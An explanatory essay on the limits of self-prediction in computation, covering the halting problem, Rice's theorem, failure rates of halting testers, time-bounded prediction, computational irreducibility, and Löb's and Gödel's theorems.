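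An outside observer is much better placed to predict a program such as Quiz. A faster computer can run a copy of Quiz on the question that defeats it and show the result before the original finishes, provided the copy eventually prints something.

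## What does the halting problem rule out, and how often must a predictor fail?

Someone who runs a copy of Quiz on a faster computer may wait forever, because the copy may never print anything. No program can tell in every such case whether the wait will end, because the halting problem is undecidable.

Martin Davis, writing after Turing, named the halting problem and was apparently the first to state it, according to a 2004 correction by Jack Copeland that Lucas (2021) reports in *The origins of the halting problem*. Turing asked whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. Textbooks usually credit his 1936 paper with both the halting problem and the proof, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects examples. The proof below is the modern version.

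### The proof

Suppose that a program H decides halting. Given any program text p and any input x, H always finishes. It prints "stops" if p eventually stops on x, and "runs forever" if it doesn't. A programmer can then use H as a component of another program, D, which takes a text p and follows three steps:

1. Run H on p, with p's own text as the input.
2. If H prints "runs forever", stop.
3. If H prints "stops", go into an endless loop.

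When D runs on its own text, H has to determine in step 1 whether that same run stops. If H prints "stops", D loops forever, and if H prints "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no program decides halting.

H's speed and memory make no difference, because D waits for the result. The proof needs H to be a program, since otherwise D could not contain it, and it needs H to answer every time. Each candidate for H has a different D, so the proof doesn't produce one program that every candidate fails on.

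### A program aimed at one reasoner

Let R be a fixed reasoner that takes questions about programs. It may reply "stops", "runs forever" or "I don't know", or never reply. By the recursion theorem, there is a program C that obtains its own text, runs R on the question "Does C ever stop?" and does the opposite of what R predicts. If R replies "I don't know", this version of C stops.

| R's reply | What C does | Correct answer |
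|---|---|---|
| "stops" | loops forever | "runs forever" |
| "runs forever" | stops | "stops" |
| "I don't know" | stops | "stops" |
| no reply, ever | waits for R forever | "runs forever" |

R never gives the correct answer, but it can fail without giving a wrong one. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) classifies imperfect halting testers by how they fail. One kind always answers but is sometimes wrong, another sometimes replies "I don't know", and a third sometimes runs forever. Valmari calls a question a hard instance for a tester if the tester fails on it in any of these ways.

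C is hard for R, but other testers can get it right. A programmer can build a second tester that stores the right answer about C and otherwise copies R. The stored answer stays right because C contains R's text and reverses R's reply, so C's behavior doesn't depend on what the second tester prints. The second tester has its own hard instance, whose answer a third tester can store, and so on. Valmari uses this sequence to show that every tester has infinitely many hard instances, but no instance is hard for all testers.

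The question "Will you answer no to this question?" is different. If R replies yes or no, it is wrong, as Quiz was. If it replies "I don't know" or never replies, it hasn't answered no, so the correct answer was no, which an onlooker can say but R can't. Storing an answer in a revised version of R doesn't help, because "you" then refers to the revised version.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, apply the argument to an agent that runs a program A to predict its own choice between 0 and 1, and then chooses the other number. They conclude that A must run forever in this case, and they identify free will with this kind of unpredictability. But A could instead give a wrong answer or stop without answering. And even a device as simple as Ismael's box with two lights can reverse a prediction, so the argument gives no reason to attribute free will to an agent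 that does so.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost any question about what a program does. Let X be a property of the function a program computes, that is, of which inputs produce an output and what each output is. If at least one program has X and at least one lacks it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program text, whether that program has X.

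The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what R predicts. Suppose that R always answers, and choose one program that has X and one that lacks it. Now write a new program that obtains its own text and runs R on it to check whether it has X. The new program then behaves exactly like the program that lacks X if R answers yes, and exactly like the one that has X if R answers no, so R's answer is wrong in both cases.

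Many questions that a reasoner might ask about its own behaviour are of this kind:

- Do I ever print no?
- Do I answer every question I receive?
- Are all my answers about prime numbers correct?
- Will I print no if someone asks me whether 91 is prime?

Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than ten thousand characters. It also doesn't cover questions about speed, such as whether a program produces an answer for a given input within a million steps, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. Anyone can find out whether a program meets that limit by running it for a million steps.

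Rice's theorem rules out a method that answers the last question in the list correctly for every program text. Quiz's correct answer doesn't contradict this, because it covered only one program text.

The theorem does rule out a general-purpose component that any reasoner could call to learn facts about itself, such as whether it answers every question. The component would have to be right about every reasoner that contains it, including one that does the opposite of whatever the component predicts. The theorem also limits R's ability to detect traps such as C. R could recognize C's text and decline to answer, but infinitely many other programs behave exactly as C does, and no program can always tell whether a given program is one of them.

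### What an outsider can settle

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, examine what happens when a system declines such questions and someone else relies on its never being wrong. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if, for every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it uses randomness, any answer it has a non-zero chance of giving must be correct.
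- A group of people trusts a system if every member assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is a human-level reasoner if it has a non-zero chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove for program verification, planning and graph reachability that an accurate system that some group trusts cannot be a human-level reasoner.

In program verification, the system A has to determine whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. In the simplest case, A always finishes and uses no randomness. Panigrahy and Sharan define a program G that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A prints "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. An outsider who trusts that A is never wrong can work out that G is well-behaved. If A printed "well-behaved", G would loop forever and A would be wrong. So A doesn't print it, and G stops.

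The outsider needs no information about G that A lacks. A could reach the same conclusion by the same steps, but if it printed the conclusion, G would loop and the conclusion would be false. The outsider can state it without making it false because G doesn't read what the outsider writes, just as the box didn't read the prediction in the sealed envelope. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever.

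A planning problem consists of states, permitted moves between them, a start and a goal. The system must find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal or prove that there is none. Halting is a special case in which the states are those a program passes through, each move is one step of the program, and the goal is for the program to stop. Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a finite network. A system could search the whole network given enough time, so the theorem for this task concerns systems that have too little time to do so.

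Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for the properties in Rice's theorem. It requires that A always finishes and that running A doesn't by itself give a program the property. They apply the same method to checking whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

Letting A be uncertain doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it prints "halts" with probability p above zero, the program it is given halts with probability within 0.25 of p, and similarly for "does not halt". For any calibrated system that always finishes, they construct a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. This program runs the system on the program's own text many times to estimate whether the system prints "halts" more than half the time, then loops forever if so and halts if not.

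"Human-level" is a demanding standard here, because missing a single instance is enough to fail it. The comparison is also uneven, because the outsider's proof assumes that A is accurate. If A isn't accurate, G may loop. A second program that took A's accuracy as an axiom could settle the question about G as well as a person could, so the theorem doesn't show that people can do something machines can't. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does. They distinguish their result from those of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds surpass machines, and they note the objection that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

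They also accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". How many instances it must miss depends on how one counts programs.

### Almost every program, on one kind of machine

The most optimistic result is in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013), which first appeared in a journal in 2006. It concerns Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. Each square holds 0 or 1, and the machine starts at the left end of a tape full of zeros. A program with n states, not counting a special halt state, has 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction specifies one of n + 1 next states, one of two symbols to write, and a move left or right, so there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs with n states.

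A set of programs has asymptotic probability one if the proportion of n-state programs that belong to it approaches 1 as n grows. Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that there is a set B of programs with three properties:

1. B has asymptotic probability one.
2. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a program belongs to B.
3. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a program in B halts.

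Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the program's size, up to a constant factor.

B contains the programs that halt or run off the left end of the tape before repeating a state. A program with n states must halt, run off the tape, or repeat a state within n steps, so running it for n steps shows whether it is in B and, if so, whether it halts.

B contains almost all programs because a program with a huge number of states nearly always enters a new state at each of its early steps. Among programs that reach a new state in the same way, half move left next and half move right, so the head moves like a random walk. George Pólya proved that a random walk of this kind eventually runs off the end of the tape with probability 1. Half of all programs run off on their first move, and about another eighth do so on their third, after moving right, left and left.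 However, 99 percent of programs have run off only after more than 6,000 steps, so B contains almost all programs only when the number of states is very large.

The algorithm succeeds because almost every program crashes before doing anything interesting. Hamkins and Miasnikov count a crash as not halting, so by their definition almost no programs halt. If they had counted a crash as halting, almost all programs would halt, and the theorem would still hold.

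The proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions, because there is no end for the head to run off. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave that case open, as does *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007). Hamkins and Miasnikov do have a weaker result for two-way tapes. The proportion of programs with no instruction leading to the halt state approaches 1/e², or about 13.5 percent. These programs never halt and are easy to recognize.

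Valmari describes cases like this as an anomaly "stealing the result", and gives another example, an invented language called SpaciousC++. A SpaciousC++ program runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise stops immediately. Programmers can still write everything they could write in C++, but a tester that only counts spaces is right about nearly all programs.

Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, show that whether halting can be predicted for almost all programs depends on the choice of machine. They number programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and start with any universal machine V. One new machine runs V's program y when it receives the number y², and prints 0 and halts for every number that isn't a square. Only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares, so the machine is certain to halt on the other 99.9 percent.

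Another machine runs V's program 1 for every odd number (half of all numbers), program 2 for another quarter, program 3 for another eighth, and so on. An algorithm that could identify a set containing almost all numbers and decide halting for every number in it would have to cover at least one copy of every program. It would then solve V's halting problem, which is impossible.

### Machines that don't pad their programs

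*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) excludes tricks such as SpaciousC++ by considering only optimal machines. The programs are strings of 0s and 1s that take no input. A machine U is optimal if, for every other machine V, there is a constant c such that U can produce any output of V from a program at most c bits longer than V's program for it. SpaciousC++ is not optimal because its useful programs are twice as long as they need to be.

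For an algorithm A, let εₙ(A) be the fraction of all strings of length at most n for which A fails to say correctly whether U halts. Giving no answer counts as a failure, and so does giving a wrong one. This fraction may keep rising and falling as n grows. Its liminf is the lowest level to which it keeps returning, or comes arbitrarily close, and its limsup is the highest such level. Bienvenu and colleagues prove the following for every optimal machine:

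- For every A, the liminf of εₙ(A) is greater than 0.
- There is an ε > 0 such that, for every A, the limsup of εₙ(A) is at least ε.
- For every ε > 0, there is an A for which the liminf of εₙ(A) is at most ε.

The first statement means that each predictor's failure rate eventually stays above some positive level, though the level may differ between predictors. The second means that every predictor's failure rate exceeds the same positive level at infinitely many lengths. The third allows a predictor to do very well at infinitely many other lengths. The first two also hold for algorithms that toss coins.

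If A may abstain but must never be wrong, the third statement is true for some optimal machines and false for others, including every effectively optimal machine. For any other programming language, an effectively optimal machine has a translator that always finishes and adds at most a constant number of bits to each program.

The proof of the first statement uses Hₙ, the number of programs of length at most n that halt. Anyone who knew n and Hₙ could run all programs of length at most n in parallel until Hₙ of them had halted, and would then know that the rest never will. They could list the outputs of the halted programs and pick a string that isn't on the list. If Hₙ had a description much shorter than n bits, this procedure could be written as a program of at most n bits that prints the chosen string, so the string would have been on the list, which is a contradiction. Describing Hₙ therefore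 takes about n bits.

Suppose a predictor fails on only 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the strings. Counting its "halts" answers gives an estimate of Hₙ, and correcting the estimate takes only about n − d bits. Hₙ has no description much shorter than n bits, so d can't be large and the failure rate can't be close to zero.

Bienvenu and colleagues also analyse the simplest predictor, which runs a program for t steps and, if it hasn't halted, assumes it never will. Let BB(m) be the longest running time of any program of at most m bits that eventually halts. To be wrong about at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings, the predictor must wait at least about BB(k) steps, apart from a correction to k that grows only like log k. BB grows faster than any computable function, so reducing the failure rate by waiting longer quickly becomes hopeless.

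A failure rate above zero can still be extremely small. Valmari proves that a similar constant, c, exists for C++ programs without comments, together with their inputs. For every tester that is never wrong but may reply "I don't know", there are infinitely many sizes at which the halting instances that get this reply make up at least a fraction c of all instances, and so do the non-halting instances that get it. The proof gives c as 1 divided by twice 256 to the power L + 1, where L is the length of a particular program. If L were 1,000 characters, c would be smaller than 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. The real failure rate may be much higher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one large enough to notice.

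All these figures are proportions of possible program texts. A reasoner that predicts itself is one program, and the questions it gets about itself are not a random sample of those texts. So neither the success rate of almost 100 percent nor the failure rates above zero show how often it will be wrong about its own behaviour.

### A stored table

For any finite list of yes-or-no questions whose answers don't depend on the reply, a reasoner R can use a stored table to answer every question correctly. If the list has k questions, there are 2ᵏ ways to fill in the table. Each table gives a version of R that looks up the listed questions and handles everything else as before. If the correct answer to each question is the same for all 2ᵏ versions, then one of the tables contains all the correct answers, and the version with that table gets every question right.

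Valmari uses the same argument for halting. For any tester and any size i, there is another tester that uses a lookup table to answer correctly on every instance up to size i and behaves like the original on larger ones. Valmari adds that the correct table exists even if nobody knows which one it is.

The condition about the reply can't be dropped for questions about oneself. "Will you print no if someone asks you whether 91 is prime?" satisfies it, as long as the question about 91 isn't on the list. "Will you print no in reply to this question?" violates it, and no table entry is correct. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since "Will you print yes in reply to this question?" also violates it, yet either entry is correct.

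A table can also fail when no question is about its own answer. Suppose the first question is "Will you answer yes to the second question?" and the second is "Will you answer no to the first?" The first reply is correct only if the two replies match, and the second is correct only if they differ, so any table gets at least one of them wrong.

Quiz's forecast about 91 already showed that self-prediction is sometimes possible, and the table extends this to finite lists of questions of any length. A reasoner that runs for a limited time receives only finitely many questions. If their answers don't depend on its replies, the halting theorem doesn't force it to get any of them wrong. Looking up an answer meets the definition of self-prediction, though one could object that it isn't real foresight. Someone who also requires the reasoner to work out the answer needs a further argument, about methods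 or time, to show that it can't.

For some infinite lists of questions, no version of Quiz can answer every question correctly, even if none is worded paradoxically. Suppose Quiz can also run any program on request, and someone asks it, for each text p, "If I tell you to run p, will you ever finish?" The correct answer is yes if p halts and no if it doesn't. A version of Quiz that answered correctly for every p would decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so every version fails for some p. But for any finite number of these questions, some version answers them all correctly.

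Valmari considers programming languages in which the computer ignores everything after the end of a program, so most long texts are short programs followed by irrelevant characters. If the question is whether a program in such a language halts on an empty input, then for any positive failure rate, however small, some tester with a finite table fails no more often than that at every size.

This changes if each program receives its own full text as input. There is then a fixed positive failure rate that every tester reaches or exceeds at infinitely many program sizes. The characters that the computer ignores when running the program are now part of the input, so the program can respond to them.

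A correct table exists, but that doesn't give us a way to fill it in. Turing made a similar point about an infinite sequence of digits that no machine can compute. As far as he knew, it might be possible to calculate any given number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, getting more would require an essentially new method.

Valmari proves that a halting tester that answers correctly for every program of up to n characters must itself be at least n − e characters long, where e is a constant that depends on the programming language. For programs written in bits, Valmari reports that about n bits are enough, far fewer than a list with one entry per program would take, because the tester can store just the number of programs that halt. To find an answer, it has to run all the programs until that many have stopped, which can take as long as the slowest one that halts.

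## How quickly can a reasoner predict its own decision?

A deadline makes every decision of a program computable. Suppose Quiz has a million steps to answer a question, and failing to answer in time counts as no. Running its program for a million steps then shows what it will decide. But this prediction takes at least as long as the decision, so it leaves open whether a reasoner can know its decision early.

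Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that a reasoner can't, in general, predict its own decision. He uses "decider" to mean anything that answers a question with yes or no. His first theorem extends the halting result to deciders with unlimited time. His second theorem covers deciders with a time limit and uses a method that the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

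### The diagonal argument with a deadline

Let T be the time limit, which may grow with the combined length of the decider's program and the question. A program that hasn't answered by then counts as answering no. Suppose a general predictor P takes any program and any question and correctly reports what the program decides within the limit. Suppose also that P always finishes within the same limit with a few steps to spare. A programmer can then build P into a decider D, much as in the halting proof. D takes a text k, runs P with k as both the program and the question, and gives the opposite of the answer P reports.

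When D receives its own text, it finishes within the limit because P is fast, so its answer counts. That answer is the opposite of P's prediction, so P is wrong. Therefore, no general predictor can be both that fast and always right.

D needs a few more steps than P, to copy the text and reverse the answer. Lloyd leaves these out, but the argument still works against a predictor that uses the whole limit. By the linear speed-up theorem, any Turing machine with several tapes has a counterpart that computes the same results in half the steps, or any smaller fraction, plus about one step per symbol of input (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*). The counterpart does this by packing several symbols into one. If D uses this faster version of P, it finishes in time, provided that the limit grows faster than the length of the input.

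A slower predictor avoids the contradiction. If P takes longer than the limit, D runs out of time while waiting for it. D's failure to answer counts as no, so P can correctly report no when it finishes.

A general predictor can simulate the decider step by step, but it needs extra time to look up the decider's rules as it goes. Lloyd cites a result of Hartmanis and Stearns that time proportional to T² is enough for the diagonal case. Zwirn and Delahaye state that a universal machine with several tapes is slower than the machine it simulates by only a logarithmic factor. For a decision of a billion steps, that factor is about 30, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine.

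So an outsider with a somewhat faster computer can still get the answer first. The general result behind Lloyd's argument is the time hierarchy theorem, which says that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Aaronson points out that a single program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate every program that takes n² steps, so one agent needs only slightly more computing power than another to predict it.

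### From some decisions to every decision

Lloyd draws a stronger conclusion about self-prediction. A decider, he writes, cannot know her decision beforehand "without effectively simulating the entire decision making process". The theorem establishes that every general method is too slow for some decisions. It doesn't follow that every method is too slow for every decision, and a short program shows that this is false:

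```
n = 0
while n < 1000000:
    n = n + 1
print(0)
```

The program counts to a million and then prints 0, which is Lloyd's code for no. Anyone who can read the code knows the output at once. If a programmer changes the million to 10¹⁰⁰, the program will run for far longer than the present age of the universe, even at a billion steps per second, but the reader will still know the output in a moment. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a method that predicts this program's output quickly will be slow or wrong on some other program.

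Lloyd also gives a version of the theorem for deciders that simulate themselves. It concludes that no method can compute, within the limit, every decider's answers to questions about its own decisions. But a particular decider needs only its own answer, which for a fixed question is a single yes or no that a program can store. Lloyd is right that simulating oneself step by step takes longer than deciding, but a reasoner may have other ways to predict itself.

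For example, Lloyd and his wife ate for years at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, presumably because she remembered the earlier lunches, and Lloyd could have used the same evidence. So his feeling that the choice was open can't have come from any difficulty in predicting it.

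He nevertheless proposes a self-administered test of whether someone is likely to believe they have free will. According to the test, anyone who reasons by rules, can model their own behaviour and claims to predict their own decisions is "lying". That follows from the theorem only if the person claims to predict all their decisions early.

Quiz comes closer to Lloyd's description if it is a universal machine, one that runs any program on request and reports the result. Zwirn and Delahaye argue that nobody can speed up such a machine by more than a factor that grows very slowly, like a power of the logarithm of the input's length. A larger speedup would apply to every program the machine runs, including programs for problems that no program can solve that fast, by the time hierarchy theorem. This version of Quiz therefore has no large shortcut that works for all requests, though it can still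 have one for the request to run the counting program.

### Computational irreducibility

The counting program has a shortcut because its long calculation has no effect on what it prints. In other processes every step seems to matter. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do effectively requires almost as many steps as the process itself takes.

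Many of Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, where a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. After n steps from a single black cell, the pattern can be 2n + 1 cells wide, so computing 1,000 rows takes about a million cell updates.

Under rule 158, this work is unnecessary. With 1 for black and 0 for white, row 3 is 1110011, row 4 is 111011101 and row 5 is 11100110011. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the later odd and even rows continue the same two patterns, so anyone can write down all 2,001 symbols of row 1,000 directly. Under rule 30, the rows look random, and they saw no reasonable way to skip to a later row.

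Wolfram strongly suspects that most behaviour that looks complex is irreducible, although he found one class of systems that look complex but have shortcuts. He also suspects that the human brain is irreducible, and that this is why the will appears to be free. He doesn't prove either claim or define irreducibility exactly.

Let f(n) be the nth state of a process, written as a number, and let L(n) be the time the fastest program needs to list f(1) through f(n). Zwirn and Delahaye call f irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n also produces, in order, data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁ from which the earlier states can be recovered quickly. Specifically, one fixed program must be able to turn each rᵢ into f(i) in a time that becomes negligible compared with the average time per state, L(i)/i. They don't require the data to be the exact earlier states, because a program could keep a slightly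 altered version of each state and correct only the last one.

From this they prove that an irreducible process has no substantial shortcut. Any program that computes f(n) can be modified so that, whenever it produces one of the rᵢ, it pauses, turns rᵢ into f(i), writes down the result and continues. The modified program lists all the states, so it needs about L(n) steps or more. The pauses add negligibly few steps, so the original program also needs about L(n) steps or more.

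Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, says that proving that any function meets the definition is an open problem. He and Delahaye list Rules 30 and 110 as candidates. They also list 2ⁿ written in decimal, but it fails because one can compute it without listing all the earlier powers. For example, to compute 2¹⁰⁰⁰, one can start with 2 and square repeatedly, doubling the result where necessary, to get the powers with exponents 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 62, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. For large n, with a fast method of multiplication, this takes far fewer steps than listing every power. If a process looks irreducible, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is.

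### Does a prediction have to contain the thing it predicts?

In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) agree with the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's criticism that a lack of shortcuts for predicting decisions might explain why people feel free, but would not show that they are free. Their example is a cook called John, who one morning remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. A computer locked in a safe has a perfect scan of John and his apartment from the night before, and it calculates the same breakfast. Krumm and Müller think John's freedom depends on whether the calculation had to include something that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife, not on whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

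They conjecture that a universal machine can reproduce the output of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however much time it takes. If so, a prediction of John would contain a copy of the relevant parts of John, and they suggest that one could then regard John as the source of his decisions.

The conjecture can't hold for all programs, although textbook universal machines work step by step. Krumm and Müller describe a program that receives an input of length ℓ, calculates the 2^ℓ-th prime number, and stops without printing anything. A universal machine can have a special rule that recognizes this program and stops at once.

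It is harder to define what it means for one machine to contain a simulation of another. Krumm and Müller first try defining it with a readout, a function that extracts the simulated program's state from the universal machine's state. This definition is too broad if the readout can do a lot of computation. A machine that only makes one mark per step would count as a simulation of every program, because the readout could count the marks and run the program for that many steps itself. Limiting the readout's running time in proportion to the amount of data it reads doesn't prevent this, because more marks give it more time.

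If the readout has to be simple in a stronger sense, the definition wrongly excludes some faithful simulations. For example, a universal machine could keep nearly all of the simulated program's working memory encrypted, and no simple readout could recover it. In their final version, Krumm and Müller require similar states of the program to correspond to similar states of the universal machine, but they have no rigorous definition of "similar". They did not prove the conjecture, and it still lacks an exact formulation.

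Proving the conjecture would not settle the question for self-prediction either. The conjecture is about universal machines, which have to reproduce the output of every program. A reasoner predicting itself has to deal with only one program, which might be one of the exceptions.

### A forecast that arrives in time and is wrong

Wani and colleagues consider a laboratory controller that does the opposite of what a predictor forecasts. They prove their result for any predictor program that always produces its forecast within a known number of steps.

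The central proof is sound. It requires only the recursion theorem, which gives the control program its own description, and a controller that can run the predictor on that description and flip one bit before the experiment ends. The controller operates quantum equipment, but Wani and colleagues stress that the predictor fails for logical reasons and would fail even without quantum physics.

Their controller and Lloyd's diagonal decider both do the opposite of the prediction, but they have different deadlines. The decider must answer within T steps, so it can't wait for a predictor that takes longer. The controller can wait, because the experiment ends only after the predictor's deadline. Giving the predictor more time therefore only lengthens the experiment. Making random choices doesn't help the predictor either, because the controller reverses whatever forecast it receives.

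Wani and colleagues have designed the experiment but not run it. A single photon would travel through an interferometer, which splits the photon's path in two and then rejoins the branches. The controller's setting determines which of two detectors the photon reaches. The photon has to be in flight while the predictor runs and the controller adjusts the setting. If those steps took a millisecond, the path would have to be about 300 kilometres long, so it would be more practical to release the photon afterwards.

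To prevent the failure, they recommend blocking every route by which an analysis of the current run's program could affect that run's result. Engineers could still store the analysis or use it to prepare later runs, and sensor readings could still guide the current one. Among other measures, they suggest keeping the program's description in protected memory. That wouldn't be enough for a controller that can run arbitrary programs, because it could rebuild its own description, as a quine does. They also note that the theorem concerns the worst case, and a predictor that fails here may be accurate on the vast majority of ordinary experiments.

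### Shortcuts that remain open

A reasoner that doesn't act against its forecasts can use its habits to predict its decisions. Zwirn describes Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white squares that turns left or right depending on the colour of its square, changes that colour and moves on. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. It then repeats a 104-step cycle that carries it away in a straight line, and someone who has seen one cycle can use simple arithmetic to work out its position a billion steps later. A reasoner with a record of its own decisions can look for similar regularities, though its habits may change when its circumstances do.

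A reasoner can also look up stored results. This works even for an irreducible process, because irreducibility concerns methods that work for every n. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for any single result, the fastest program just prints it. But somebody has to do the calculation first, so a lookup can't answer a question that nobody has worked out before.

Coarse questions are often easier to answer than detailed ones. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature. Similarly, people may know that they will turn down an invitation long before they know what words they will use. But the decisions in Lloyd's theorem are as coarse as possible, a single yes or no, and no general method can predict all of them early. So *Mastering Uncertainty* can't be right in general when it attributes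 irreducibility to our failure to identify the relevant variables.

Sometimes a reasoner can tell the result from the program text, as with the counting program. But by Rice's theorem, no program can recognize every program that always prints 0, so a reasoner may have a shortcut and never find it. An unsuccessful search also leaves less time to decide.

A shortcut for predicting a decision can also become the way the decision is made. Suppose Quiz normally takes a million steps to answer a certain question, but discovers a reliable way to get the same answer in a thousand. It can store the answer as a forecast and carry on with the other 999,000 steps, but they won't change the answer. If it answers as soon as it has the result, it is now using the shortcut to decide, and it again learns its decision only when it makes it.

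## Can a reasoner prove that its own conclusions are true?

A reasoner that argues by proof, in a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic, cannot prove that all its conclusions are true, or even that they will never contradict one another. These limits follow from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Extra time doesn't help, because the theorems limit which proofs exist. Logicians have found several ways to avoid part of the problem, but each has drawbacks.

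### Löb's theorem, line by line

Let T be a formal system that has enough arithmetic to treat its own proofs as numbers, as Peano arithmetic does, and whose axioms a program can list. As before, □φ means that T has a proof of φ. If □ is defined in the standard way, it has three properties:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ.

Property (a) holds because a proof is a finite object, so a calculation in T can confirm that it is a proof. Property (b) holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. Property (c) means that the reasoning behind (a) can be carried out within T.

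Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ", so T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). L can refer to itself because Gödel's method applies a template to its own text, which is also how a quine prints itself. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the definition of L.
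2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by (a) from line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by (b) from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by (b) again.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, which is the assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is exactly what L says.
10. □L, by (a) from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the contradiction ⊥. The assumption □⊥ → ⊥ then means that T has no proof of a contradiction, which is to say that T is consistent. If T proves this assumption, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥. A consistent system that meets the conditions therefore cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel found this result 24 years before Löb's theorem, by a different method.

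### Why endorsing every proof proves everything

Let φ be the false statement "91 is prime". Then L is the sentence "if L is provable, then 91 is prime". Suppose that T proves □ψ → ψ for every sentence ψ, so that someone working in T can assume that whatever T proves is true. They can then argue that if L is provable, so is "91 is prime", and therefore 91 is prime. This conditional is L itself, so they have proved L. L is therefore provable, and it follows that 91 is prime.

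The argument doesn't use any property of the number 91, so the same steps would prove 0 = 1. The endorsement seemed harmless because it was only a claim about what would follow if a proof existed. With L, that conditional claim becomes the missing part of the proof.

Löb's theorem gives no reason to doubt that T is sound, but it has odd consequences for false statements. Peano arithmetic proves that 91 is not prime, but it cannot prove that it doesn't also prove that 91 is prime. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves every statement.

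The version of Quiz that searches through the proofs of Peano arithmetic shows how this differs from self-prediction. When Quiz is asked whether 91 is prime, it finds a proof that 91 is not prime and prints "no". Peano arithmetic can prove that Quiz will print "no", because the search up to that point is a finite calculation, but it cannot prove that the list contains no later proof that 91 is prime. So Quiz can predict its answer without having a proof that its method is consistent.

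The formula □φ exactly defines what T proves, and T can correctly check whether any given sequence is one of its own proofs. The missing theorem is therefore not due to a vague or partial self-model, and a more detailed description of T would not supply it.

### Help from a stronger system

The most direct workaround is to use a stronger system. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. One can also add the statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to Peano arithmetic as a new axiom. In both cases Gödel's theorem also applies to the new system, so someone who doubted the first system would now have to trust a stronger one.

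A system that proves another system's consistency need not be stronger in every respect. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in a system that has much less induction over ordinary numbers but allows induction along one particular, much longer ordering, so neither system contains the other. His proof may reassure someone who finds its principles clearer than those of Peano arithmetic, but it relies on a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

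A system can also prove that parts of itself are consistent. Induction in Peano arithmetic is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that a formula can express. For any particular number n, Peano arithmetic proves that its first n axioms are consistent. Quiz could therefore prove that no two answers it derives from the first million axioms will contradict each other. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general statement "for every n, the first n axioms are consistent". Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so the general statement implies that Peano arithmetic as a whole is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

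A system must be stronger than any system it proves sound. An agent that insisted on proving its successors sound would therefore have to give each of them a weaker system than its own.

### Systems too weak for the theorem

Dan Willard instead weakened the system until Gödel's theorem no longer applied. His self-verifying theories use subtraction and division as the basic operations, so "x times y is z" is expressed as "z divided by y is x". They do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Without that result, they can describe proofs but cannot carry out Gödel's diagonal argument about them.

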